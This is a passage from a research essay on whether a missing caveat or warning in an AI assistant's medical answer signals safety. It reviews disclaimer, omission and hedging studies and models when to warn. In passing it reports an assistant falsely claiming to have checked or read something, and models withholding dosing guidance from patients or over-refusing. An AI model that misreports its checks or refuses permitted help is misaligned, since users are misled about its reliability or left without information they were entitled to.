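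Real users seldom find out whether a pair was dangerous, so half of the participants should play without feedback. The groups with selective and random warnings would then have the same experience, since both would see ten warnings in 20 answers and couldn't tell which were deserved. If both groups felt as safe as the people who had learned that selective warnings were reliable, they would be assuming that the assistant's warnings match the danger. That assumption would be wrong for the group with random warnings, who would treat a 50% risk as a 10% risk.

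Such an experiment would need many participants, because each person can be surprised by the last answer only once. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. With groups that size, the four groups with feedback would need 2,800 people, and the version without feedback would need about as many again. The researchers should also use several pairs for the last question, in case one of the invented names sounds dangerous.

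A further variation could show whether people infer from a missing warning that an answer is safe. Just before the last question, the assistant would tell some participants that it will keep its answers short from now on, which gives them another explanation for a missing warning. If participants who received selective warnings had been taking silence as a sign of safety, this announcement should make them feel less safe and check more. Some might check more just because the announcement caught their attention, so other participants should get an equally noticeable message about something irrelevant, such as a new colour scheme.

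## How reliably do assistants warn when a warning is needed?

A missing warning is evidence of safety only if the assistant warns more often about hazards than about harmless things, but few researchers have compared the two rates. Most have counted how often caveats appear overall, which doesn't show whether they appear in the answers that need them, or how often answers lack something that experts consider necessary, which doesn't show how often the assistant warns needlessly.

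### The fall in medical disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers in models' answers to 500 questions based on common patient searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They also gave models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" On text questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. On images, they report a fall from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

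The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly reflects its answers about mental health. It gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of those answers but in only 0.3% of its answers about medicines. Someone asking it about aspirin and sertraline would almost never have seen one, so disclaimers on that topic could hardly have become rarer. Rates also differed widely among models from the same year. Among 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

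The 2025 average for images doesn't fit the rates for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only for 3.1% of skin photographs. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. A simple average of the four models is about 10%, which would still be roughly half the 2023 rate.

By 2025, disclaimers on text answers were so rare that users could learn very little from their absence. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors judged between 5% and 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. If 10% of a chatbot's answers were unsafe and 1% had disclaimers, then even with every disclaimer on an unsafe answer, an answer without one would still have a 9.1% chance of being unsafe.

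Sharma and colleagues also found that models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). They consider this a safety concern, because even an accurate model makes mistakes. The correlation doesn't justify trusting an assistant because it rarely gives disclaimers. Newer models tended to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so release date could explain the whole correlation. The correlation also doesn't help a user tell which of a single model's answers are wrong.

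### Advice to see a doctor

Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the study by Sharma and colleagues, but Reis found that 89% of its answers explicitly told the patient to see a professional. The results differ partly because Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. The questions also differed, as Reis used messages from people with undiagnosed symptoms, who more obviously needed a doctor than someone asking what a test measures.

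A similar disagreement surrounds Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a 2026 Guardian investigation reprinted by the Irish Examiner, Gregory found no disclaimer on the health advice that users see first. A disclaimer appeared only if they clicked "Show more", at the very end and in smaller, lighter type. Google didn't dispute this, but replied that the summaries themselves often recommend seeking medical attention "when appropriate".

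The disclaimer at the end is the same whatever medical advice appears above it, so readers can't learn anything about a particular answer from it. Advice inside the summary could be more informative, as long as it appears when people need it.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, checked the results of 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care for advice to consult a health professional. Google showed an AI overview for 84% of the searches, and 11% of those overviews included the advice. Hu and colleagues call this concerning, but they acknowledge that nobody has established which questions needed it. Some questions, such as when babies start to smile, don't require a doctor. If only a tenth of the questions did, 11% could be about right.

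Overviews explicitly urged people to consult a professional in 13% to 21% of cases when the question was whether something was safe, such as juice for infants, but in no more than 9% for any other type of question. Some search pages also had a featured snippet, an answer that Google copies from a website. Hu and colleagues compared 322 pairs of overviews and snippets. In about 12% of them, the two differed in ways such as how serious they made a risk sound or what conditions they attached, so a caveat missing from one could be in the other.

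A newer audit of Google found better results for emergencies. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google in September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. Of the 413 overviews they could mark on emergency referral, 94.9% directed people to care with appropriate urgency. Emergencies are easier to recognise than most risks in pregnancy, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Google improved after Hu and colleagues did their searches in April 2025.

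### What assistants leave out

An answer can advise going to hospital but omit what to do on the way. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and symptoms to watch for. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for errors. Brevity explains part of the low score, because the overviews averaged 283 words and the doctors had written their marking schemes for somewhat longer chatbot answers.

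Omissions also make up most of the errors when doctors consult AI. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Wu and colleagues, who gave 31 models 100 real cases from specialist consultations. Of the clinical errors, 76.6% were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test, a medicine or more urgent care. This figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how often the models left out something they should have included.

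In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) examined answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 to 2,075 mental health questions. Human annotators found that 13.2% of the answers omitted important clinical or safety guidance. The figure was 36.2% for questions about crisis and suicidality, although only 4.3% of those answers contained a false or invented statement. A reader who checked every sentence in those answers would usually have found no errors, but might still not have learned where to get urgent help.

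The miss rate can also depend heavily on the product. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, researchers assessed 40 answers from each of four chatbots. ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers that failed to refer the patient for a needed examination, Claude gave five, Gemini gave 15 and Microsoft's Copilot gave 16. The researchers judged none of Copilot's unsafe answers to be overconfident, so their tone wouldn't have alerted a patient to the missing referral.

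These studies all used prepared questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, instead collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers in the 15,555 conversations about health. Depending on the country, 20.6% to 26.3% of these conversations contained at least one answer rated high-risk. Recurring faults included missing safety warnings, unsafe doses, harmful self-diagnosis and failure to refer people to professionals.

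Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then gave the rating model a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe no longer did. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. Advice to fast, for example, may need no warning for a healthy adult but needs one for someone with an ulcer. ChatGPT may not have had access to all of those chats, but a user who had mentioned an ulcer could easily assume that the advice took it into account.

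Newer models weren't reliably safer. In all four countries, the high-risk rate rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought harder or more personal problems to later models, which would raise the rate even if the models had improved.

### Who is asking, and how

Gringras tested whether models tell patients less than they tell doctors, using a benchmark of 60 medical scenarios. In most of them, a cautious answer could leave the patient in danger. In one, a patient has ten days of the tranquilliser alprazolam left and can't find a doctor to prescribe more. Stopping alprazolam suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned the patient about this in all five of its answers but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the same question appeared to come from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule every time.

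All five models that Gringras could compare withheld more from patients than from doctors. On a scale from 0 to 4, the harm from omissions was 0.38 points higher for patients (p = 0.003), or 0.22 points higher when a different model did the scoring. Patients were less likely to receive advice that safety training might discourage, such as the dosing schedule. Other essential advice, such as confirming that stopping suddenly is dangerous, showed no significant difference. The study therefore found missing guidance but little sign of missing warnings. Patients could still wrongly conclude from the missing guidance that, for instance, no safer way to stop exists.

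The versions differed in wording and some clinical details, as well as in who the user appeared to be. The scoring was also uncertain. The other scoring model found no harm from omissions in 86.6% of the answers where a detailed evaluation found some. Two doctors who used that model's marking scheme agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other, so the scheme itself seems to miss some omissions. Any published omission rate depends on such decisions about what an answer had to include.

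Ni and colleagues compared otherwise similar questions and found that the user's stated background, such as age or education, had no effect on whether the answer omitted something important, but wording did matter. Questions whose answers had such omissions described the user's situation at greater length (an average of 21.6 words, compared with 12.9), with more complex sentences and more pronouns with unclear meanings. A longer description may just give the model more to address, but someone in distress could easily write this way.

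A question's slant seems to matter less. Hu and colleagues wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 157 questions, such as whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe. The share of overviews that included advice to consult a professional didn't differ significantly between versions (p = 0.095).

### Does a missing hedge mean that the model is confident?

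Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. If an assistant writes "Leave eight hours between them" and three of its next ten answers contradict that, its estimated confidence in the statement is 70%. Yona and colleagues used a version of this method in 2024 to study faithful expression of uncertainty, which means that a model's wording conveys as much confidence as the model has. By that standard, the assistant's statement would be too decisive, because it has no hedge to reflect the 30% doubt.

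Faithful wording can still mislead users about the facts. A model that lacks information about an interaction may call the combination safe all ten times it is asked, and an answer without a hedge would then be fully faithful.

Yona and colleagues judged wording by how decisive it sounds to people. But a model could use "perhaps" unusually and still be informative if it always used the word at the same level of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

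The averages worked fairly well on similar questions but less well on different kinds of questions. GPT-5's typical error rose from 0.11 on similar questions to 0.26 on different ones, on a confidence scale from 0 to 1. A user who has learned what "probably" means in an assistant's answers about history therefore can't assume it means the same in answers about medicines.

Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings was 0.86 with these sentences included and 0.39 without them. For the open model Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. This suggests whether a sentence has a hedge is a steadier guide to the model's confidence than which hedge it has. But Liu and Cohan had told the models to use hedges when uncertain. An assistant without that instruction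 might leave them out more often, and its unhedged sentences would then be weaker evidence of confidence.

How confident a hedged answer sounds varies by language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed in hedged answers. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned more confidence than most others to the least certain wordings, while Japanese speakers assigned less to the most certain ones. If a weak hedge already sounds fairly confident to an Italian reader, leaving it out changes that reader's impression less.

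Terranova and colleagues also tested calibration, which compares confidence with correctness. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it conveys 80% confidence. Models were better calibrated in English than in the other six languages. Calibration was also better when the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model than when they judged its confidence from its words. Users see only the words, so they miss some of the available information about how likely an answer is to be right.

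### Why caveats go missing

Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why disclaimers declined, because companies don't publish enough about how their models work. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports the researchers' observation that no consistent, enforceable regulation requires medical disclaimers. Companies are therefore largely free to decide whether to include them, and they face conflicting pressures.

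Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, usually in imitation of human raters, can teach the model to sound sure when it isn't. Terranova and colleagues cite 2023 research by Tian and colleagues, which found that reward models tend to favour confident answers. But in Terranova and colleagues' own tests, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made models' stated confidence better calibrated and their internal probabilities less well calibrated.

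Companies also train models to drop needless caveats, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3 Instant after users complained. Users can complain about an unnecessary warning because they see it, but someone who never receives a necessary one may not know it was missing.

Gringras suggests that training can also be lopsided in the other direction, penalising harmful statements heavily but omissions hardly at all. A model trained this way does best by refusing to help or sending the user elsewhere, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. This could explain why models frequently tell people to see a doctor even as their disclaimers disappear. The evidence is thin, though. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients, but found almost no relationship among the five models (ρ = 0.10).

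Instructions from businesses and users can also remove caveats, and published rates mostly don't account for this. Reis told each model only that it was a helpful assistant, and Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through programming interfaces. An app may add hidden instructions about tone or length, so its users could see many more or many fewer caveats than these studies found.

Some models vary more than others in whether they give a disclaimer for the same problem. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) described ten eye problems to each model five times. For six of the ten, ChatGPT-4o sometimes gave a disclaimer and sometimes didn't. When the patient had suddenly lost vision in one eye, it gave a disclaimer in two of the five conversations. DeepSeek R1 was consistent for all but one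 problem.

### How much a missing caveat is worth

A few of these studies allow a rough calculation of how much a missing caveat should change the odds of a hazard. The most encouraging result comes from Reis, who had a doctor and a psychologist grade the urgency of each patient's symptoms. Explicit advice to see a professional was missing from only four of the 160 answers to highly urgent cases (2.5%), compared with 131 of the other 748 (17.5%). The chance that a case was highly urgent was therefore 18% across all answers but 3% among those without the advice, which is about a sevenfold drop in the odds. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o, one of the four models tested, graded all the answers, including its own, and agreed only moderately well with doctors on some of them.

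Disclaimers on medical images once carried some information too. GPT-4 Turbo gave them for 34% of mammograms overall but for 52% of those most suggestive of cancer. A missing disclaimer would have lowered the chance that a mammogram was among the most suggestive from 20% to about 15%. GPT-4.5 never gave disclaimers on mammograms, so a missing one was no indication of how suggestive of cancer the image was.

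In Knebel and colleagues' study of ten eye problems, a missing disclaimer clearly wasn't a sign of safer advice. ChatGPT-4o never gave a disclaimer for three of the problems, and 11 of its 15 answers about them were potentially harmful, compared with 14 of 35 for the rest. For the problems where DeepSeek R1 never gave a disclaimer, 8 of its 20 answers were potentially harmful, compared with 11 of 30 for the rest. All ten answers about a scratched cornea were potentially harmful, but DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer every time and ChatGPT-4o never did. Ten problems are too few to show that a missing disclaimer is a sign of more harmful advice.

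These results probably differ because a model could recognise an emergency from the symptoms Reis's patients described, while the harm in the eye study came from the model's own advice. A model that doesn't detect its mistake is unlikely to add a caveat. A missing caveat is therefore better evidence that the situation the user described isn't urgent than that the answer is correct.

| What is missing | Where | What a user can conclude |
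|---|---|---|
| Explicit advice to see a doctor | Undiagnosed symptoms | The case is much less likely to be urgent |
| Advice to consult a professional | Pregnancy and baby care | Unclear, because nobody knows which questions needed it |
| "I am not a doctor" | Most medical questions | Almost nothing |
| Crisis guidance | Suicidality, with Llama 3.3 | Little, because the model often omits guidance people need |
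| A hedge | Factual questions, when told to hedge | The model is probably more confident, but may be wrong |
| An interaction warning | Pairs of medicines | Unknown |

The last row is the one that matters to the user with the aspirin. None of these studies compares how often an assistant warns about dangerous pairs of medicines with how often it warns about safe ones. A company could measure this by taking several hundred pairs of each kind from a pharmacist's database and asking its assistant about each pair several times. It should use the same app and settings its customers use, and include some long conversations in which the user mentioned one of the medicines much earlier.

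## How should an assistant decide when to add a caveat?

Even if a company knew how often its assistant warned about dangerous and safe pairs of medicines, it would still have to decide how often the assistant should warn about each. Warning about every pair would catch every hazard, but users couldn't tell from the warnings which pairs were dangerous. The companies that build assistants have published rules relevant to this choice, but these rules leave most borderline cases to the model.

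### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules, organised around five values. One is honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that the model adapts its style to people's preferences.

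A caveat can be a matter of honesty or of style. "I am not a doctor" at the end of every answer is mostly style, whereas "I found nothing on this combination" expresses real doubt. If a model learns that a user likes short answers, it should drop the routine disclaimer but keep the statement of doubt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly says that tone can follow hints from context, but only an explicit instruction can change defaults such as truthfulness, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the October version kept this distinction between strong and weak defaults.

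OpenAI and Anthropic both discourage needless caveats. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan and mention the heavy regulation the business would face. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model starts with ethical questions instead. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists needless caveats and unrequested lecturing among the failings of an over-cautious assistant.

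OpenAI and Anthropic also want their models to volunteer some information. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI lets the model point out consequences a user has overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, but leaves the decision to the user. Anthropic asks Claude to share relevant information unless something outweighs doing so, such as a business's legitimate reason for withholding it.

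OpenAI acknowledges that models don't always follow these rules. Horn (2026) complained in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* that models from both companies often add a qualification even when the right answer is simply yes or no. This is one user's impression, but if Horn is right that hedges have little to do with whether a claim is true, a missing hedge isn't evidence that the claim is true.

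Neither company seems to ask its model to consider what a user will infer from a missing caveat, given the caveats in earlier answers. Both forbid deliberate deception, which Anthropic explicitly says includes creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. These rules would cover an assistant that knew aspirin interacts with sertraline and hid this by describing the drugs favorably, but not one that warned about ibuprofen twice and then failed to warn about aspirin without intending to mislead.

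HealthBench, the OpenAI test that Agnoli and colleagues used to audit Google, treats needless hedging as a fault. One of its seven themes, how models respond under uncertainty, covers three kinds of question: those with no real uncertainty, those where the model could reduce the uncertainty by asking for more information, and those where nothing could remove it. A good answer to the first kind doesn't hedge. But the score for this theme also depends on factors such as accuracy and completeness, so a model can improve its score without hedging any better. Users therefore can't get a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for hedges from the score.

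### A rule for a single answer

If an assistant gives no warning, the expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A warning removes part of that harm but has a cost of its own, including the user's time and any unnecessary precautions. The assistant should therefore warn when:

probability of harm × size of harm × chance that the warning prevents it > cost of the warning

In the earlier calculations, a visit to the pharmacist counted as 1 and a bad interaction as 20. Suppose that 40% of users would ask a pharmacist about a pair of medicines unprompted, that 80% would ask after a warning, and that the pharmacist always catches the problem. The warning then has a 40% chance of preventing the harm. It adds an average of 0.4 visits per user, and reading it adds perhaps 0.1, for a total burden of 0.5.

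The probabilities in the next table are invented, but the two pairs with sertraline have the same probability because the NHS gives similar advice about both.

| Pair | Probability of harm | Benefit of warning | Cost of warning | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen and aspirin | 30% | 2.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ibuprofen and sertraline | 20% | 1.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Aspirin and sertraline | 20% | 1.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
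| Ibuprofen and paracetamol | 1% | 0.08 | 0.5 | No |

With these figures, the assistant should warn whenever the probability of harm is above 6.25%. If the harm were ten times as bad, the threshold would be about 0.6%, so the assistant may need to warn about a rare but deadly interaction but not about a more common upset stomach.

An assistant should consider how likely a caveat is to prevent harm as much as how serious the danger is. If a user asks about taking two medicines together, "I am not a doctor" will probably do little to change what they do, even if the combination is dangerous, because most people already know that a chatbot isn't a doctor. "Ask a pharmacist, because these can cause bleeding together" gives them something to do and a reason to do it. A warning about a danger the user has just described is also unlikely to prevent much harm.

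The same rule works for hedges if the probability of harm is replaced with the probability that the claim is wrong. A 10% chance of being wrong calls for a hedge when the claim is about a drug dose, but rarely when it is about a film's release date.

Sometimes a question is better than a caveat. If aspirin is risky mainly for people with a history of ulcers, the assistant could ask whether the user has had one. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), under OpenAI's October rules the model should reveal its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, instead of deciding silently.

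### How one answer affects the others

The rule so far doesn't account for earlier answers. The user had already seen two warnings about ibuprofen, which made the lack of a warning about aspirin and sertraline more reassuring.

Suppose that after those two warnings, only 10% of users would ask about a pair that came without one. A warning about aspirin and sertraline would then raise the share of users who ask a pharmacist by 70 percentage points instead of 40. Its benefit would rise from 1.6 to 2.8 and its downside from 0.5 to 0.8. Omitting it would therefore lose 2.0 per user instead of 1.1, nearly twice as much, because the assistant warned about the other pairs.

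The earlier warnings lower the threshold only slightly, from 6.25% to about 5.7%. An assistant that has started warning can keep nearly the same threshold, but it needs to be more careful not to miss a risk above it.

Leaving out a warning can also save users trouble. In this example, the earlier warnings lead 30% of users to take the lack of one as reassurance and skip a visit to a pharmacist about ibuprofen and paracetamol, which would almost always be a wasted trip. Such reassurance helps overall if the average risk among answers without warnings is below 5%, the level at which a visit becomes worthwhile. That average is well below 5% for the careful assistant described earlier, but above it for the sparing one.

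A needless warning also affects other answers. Warning about ibuprofen and paracetamol would produce a net loss of 0.42. Suppose it also made two in every hundred users ignore a later warning that they would otherwise have followed. If the later warning is about a pair with a 20% risk, each missed visit is a net loss of 3, because the visit would have prevented 4 of expected harm and carried a burden of 1. The needless warning therefore adds a loss of 0.06 for each later warning of this kind, and after seven of them the indirect loss equals the direct one.

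No one seems to have measured this effect for AI assistants. It probably isn't zero, because the students whose alarm often gave false alarms became slower to respond to true ones.

### Comparing the policies

The same invented figures can show how different policies would affect someone who asks about all three dangerous pairs. In this example, each visit settles the question for one pair, but a warning about all three medicines leads to a single visit that covers all three pairs.

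| Policy | Expected harm | Visits and reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning covering all three pairs | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| A separate warning for each pair | 2.8 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Warnings for the two ibuprofen pairs only | 5.6 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| No caveats | 8.4 | 1.2 | 9.6 |

The inconsistent assistant, which warns about two pairs but not the third, still does better than one that never warns, because its two warnings prevent more harm than the missing one causes. It was right to give the first two warnings and should also have given the third.

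An assistant that applies the same threshold to similar risks gives users the most accurate picture, because they can then infer from a missing warning that the assistant estimated the risk to be below that threshold. This is hard to do because the three questions arrive one at a time, and Ni and colleagues found that omissions depend on how the user words a question. Each time the assistant warns about a medicine, it could check whether the same warning applies to the others the user has mentioned.

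That would often lead to one warning for the whole conversation, such as "Ask a pharmacist before combining any of these three." Of the policies in the table, this one put the least burden on users, though the difference is slight if users who get separate warnings save their questions for one visit. But the user may forget the warning or not realise that it applies to a medicine they bring up later.

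The assistant could instead say what it has and hasn't checked. This removes the implication that anything without a warning is safe. But the statement has to be true, and a model can write "I checked" when it hasn't, just as ChatGPT praised an essay it hadn't retrieved. Claims about checking should meet the standard OpenAI already applies to claims about memory. KIberblick reports that the model mustn't claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something if it doesn't know whether it has.

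An explicit all-clear, such as "these are safe together", removes the ambiguity of a missing warning, much as "TRUE" tags did for headlines. But a mistaken all-clear is likely to do more harm than a missing warning, as "Cancer Absent" messages did in the mammogram experiments, so giving one should require stronger evidence. An assistant that recalls no interaction might be justified in giving no warning, but it should check the combination in a reliable source before calling it safe. It should also say whom the all-clear applies to, since a combination that is fine for most people may be dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

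A standing notice takes little effort and is perfectly consistent, but if it doesn't change what people do, its result is the same as having no caveats (9.6 in the table). A more specific notice could do better. "This assistant does not check medicines for interactions" would be equally true of every answer, so it wouldn't need to change, and it would give users a clear reason not to take a missing warning as a sign of safety.

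The last option is to use few caveats and make sure nobody expects them. No one would then mistake silence for reassurance, but only 40% of users would ask about each pair on their own. This policy makes sense when an assistant is so bad at recognising hazards that its silence would mislead more people than its warnings would help. But a company can't fully control what people expect, because they also use other assistants and remember how this one used to behave.

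For the three medicines, the assistant should probably give one warning that covers them all, then a short reminder if the user returns to the subject. If it has looked up a pair, it should say so. It should call a pair safe to combine only when a source supports that, as with ibuprofen and paracetamol.

### When someone asks for no caveats

When a user says "just answer, no caveats", a warning becomes more of a burden to them, but the danger stays the same. Suppose the burden of reading one rises from 0.1 to 1. A warning about aspirin and sertraline would still be worth giving, because its benefit of 1.6 exceeds its total burden of 1.4, but one about a 10% risk would not. If the user were also likely to ignore the warning, even the 20% risk might not justify it, though a life-threatening interaction still would.

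The assistant can therefore leave out most caveats, as the user requested, but keep the most serious warnings. It should say so once, for example with "I'll leave out routine caveats but still mention serious dangers." The user then knows what they can and can't infer from a missing warning.

Anthropic's constitution similarly allows users to ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. Anthropic also wants Claude to be more cautious about requests to loosen its defaults than about requests to be more careful.

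It can be unclear how long a request for a short answer lasts. KIberblick explains that under OpenAI's October rules, the model shouldn't turn a request made in one context into a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, someone who wanted a yes or no about a film should still get a warning about their medicines the next day. But users can't see which of their requests the model is still following. OpenAI wants people never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, but a user whose warnings have disappeared has good reason to wonder. They can ask the model, which is supposed to give full and accurate answers about how it used context.

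When a business tells an assistant to leave out caveats, its customers may not know. In the earlier version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) gave developers broad latitude because it expected those who impose overly restrictive rules on users to be less competitive. This reasoning works for refusals, because customers notice them and can go elsewhere, but it works badly for missing warnings, which customers don't notice and may even prefer until something goes wrong.

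OpenAI has committed to giving ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages developers who build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. It could at least require developers who switch off safety warnings to tell their customers so, using the kind of specific standing notice described above.

### Old warnings and new models

A user whom the assistant warned about sertraline two hundred messages ago may have forgotten the warning, though the assistant may treat a second one as needless repetition. With the figures used here, a user who has forgotten and sees no reminder has a 10% chance of checking, the same as the user who took the aspirin. A reminder raises this to 80%, a gain of 2.1 for that user, while reading it is a loss of 0.1 for everyone. The reminder is worthwhile if at least one user in twenty has forgotten.

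A repeated caveat can be very short: "The pharmacist warning applies to this pair too." The assistant should also repeat the warning if it can no longer see the earlier one, because at worst the user reads the same advice twice.

A model update creates a different problem, because users may still rely on the old model's pattern of warnings. Before releasing a new model, a company could ask both versions the same questions about dangerous and safe pairs and compare how often each warns. If the new model warns about fewer of the dangerous pairs, the company should fix it or, failing that, notify users, including those whose existing chats continue on the new model. A drop in warnings about safe pairs is much less urgent, since a missing warning still means nearly the same as before.

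Changes in the published rules are a poor substitute for such a notice. OpenAI says it usually writes its rules for model behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind them. A user who reads about a new rule on caveats therefore can't assume the model already follows it.

Personalisation makes this harder still, because the same model can give two people different caveats about aspirin and sertraline if it adapts its style to each user. An average hit rate measured with default settings may be wrong for both. A company would also need to test with common user preferences, especially for short answers.

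### Highlighting the doubtful parts

An assistant can also mark the claims it is least sure of. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides an answer into separate claims and uses the model's internal activity to estimate how uncertain the model is about each one. In their example, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. The tool gives a high uncertainty score only to "1901", which is wrong because she won the physics prize in 1903.

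In a test of the tool on answers from Qwen3-14B, a small open model, human judges found 18.6% of the claims wrong. Removing the fifth of claims with the highest uncertainty scores lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.5%.

If an assistant highlighted that fifth instead of removing it, 20 out of 100 claims would be highlighted. About ten of those would be wrong, so the highlighting would give readers a useful reason to check them. But about eight of the 80 unmarked claims would also be wrong. An answer in this study typically contained about 15 claims, so on average it would have at least one unmarked error. A reader who assumed that the assistant had checked the unmarked claims would miss it.

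Highlighting more of the answer helps surprisingly little. If the assistant highlighted three-fifths of the claims, 6.3% of the others would still be wrong.

This is because Zhang and colleagues trained the tool to predict how often a model contradicts a claim when it answers the same question 20 times. They acknowledge that this measure can't reveal mistakes the model makes every time.

The display should explain that unmarked claims can also be wrong. A line such as "About one in ten unmarked claims is also wrong" would be more useful than a key showing that red means uncertain, provided the company had measured the rate for its own model. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the scores to choose which claims to check against other sources. That could correct "1901" before the user saw it, but it wouldn't correct confident mistakes, because the tool wouldn't select them for checking.

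### The case against consistent warnings

A serious objection to consistent warnings is that an assistant can warn only about hazards it recognises. For any other hazard, following the decision rule means saying nothing, and the assistant's earlier good warnings make users more likely to take that silence as a sign of safety. On this view, consistency encourages people to depend on the assistant when it can't help them, and it would be safer if they never learned to read anything into its silence.

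But erratic warnings wouldn't prevent that dependence. The user who took the aspirin drew a conclusion from an assistant that had warned them only twice, and most of the bank customers carried on without drawing any conclusion. Less consistent warnings would leave more hazards unmentioned without ensuring that users checked more often.

Users can also be right to rely on an assistant's silence when it misses some hazards. In the earlier example, where 10% of pairs were dangerous and the assistant warned about 20% of the safe ones, the risk after no warning falls below the 5% threshold once the assistant warns about more than about 62% of the dangerous pairs. If a bad interaction were ten times as harmful, it would need to warn about roughly 96% of them. So the objection is right about some assistants and hazards, and a company can find out which by measuring these rates.

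An assistant should be able to catch most known drug interactions, because it can look up each pair in a pharmacist's database instead of relying on what it learned in training. Looking things up helps much less with hazards that nobody has listed, or that depend on facts the user hasn't mentioned, such as an ulcer when the user asks about fasting.

In those areas, and wherever a company hasn't measured its hit rate, the assistant shouldn't let users rely on the absence of a caveat. It should ask for the missing facts or say in the answer itself what it hasn't considered. If the assistant couldn't look up whether aspirin interacts with sertraline, it should have said so.
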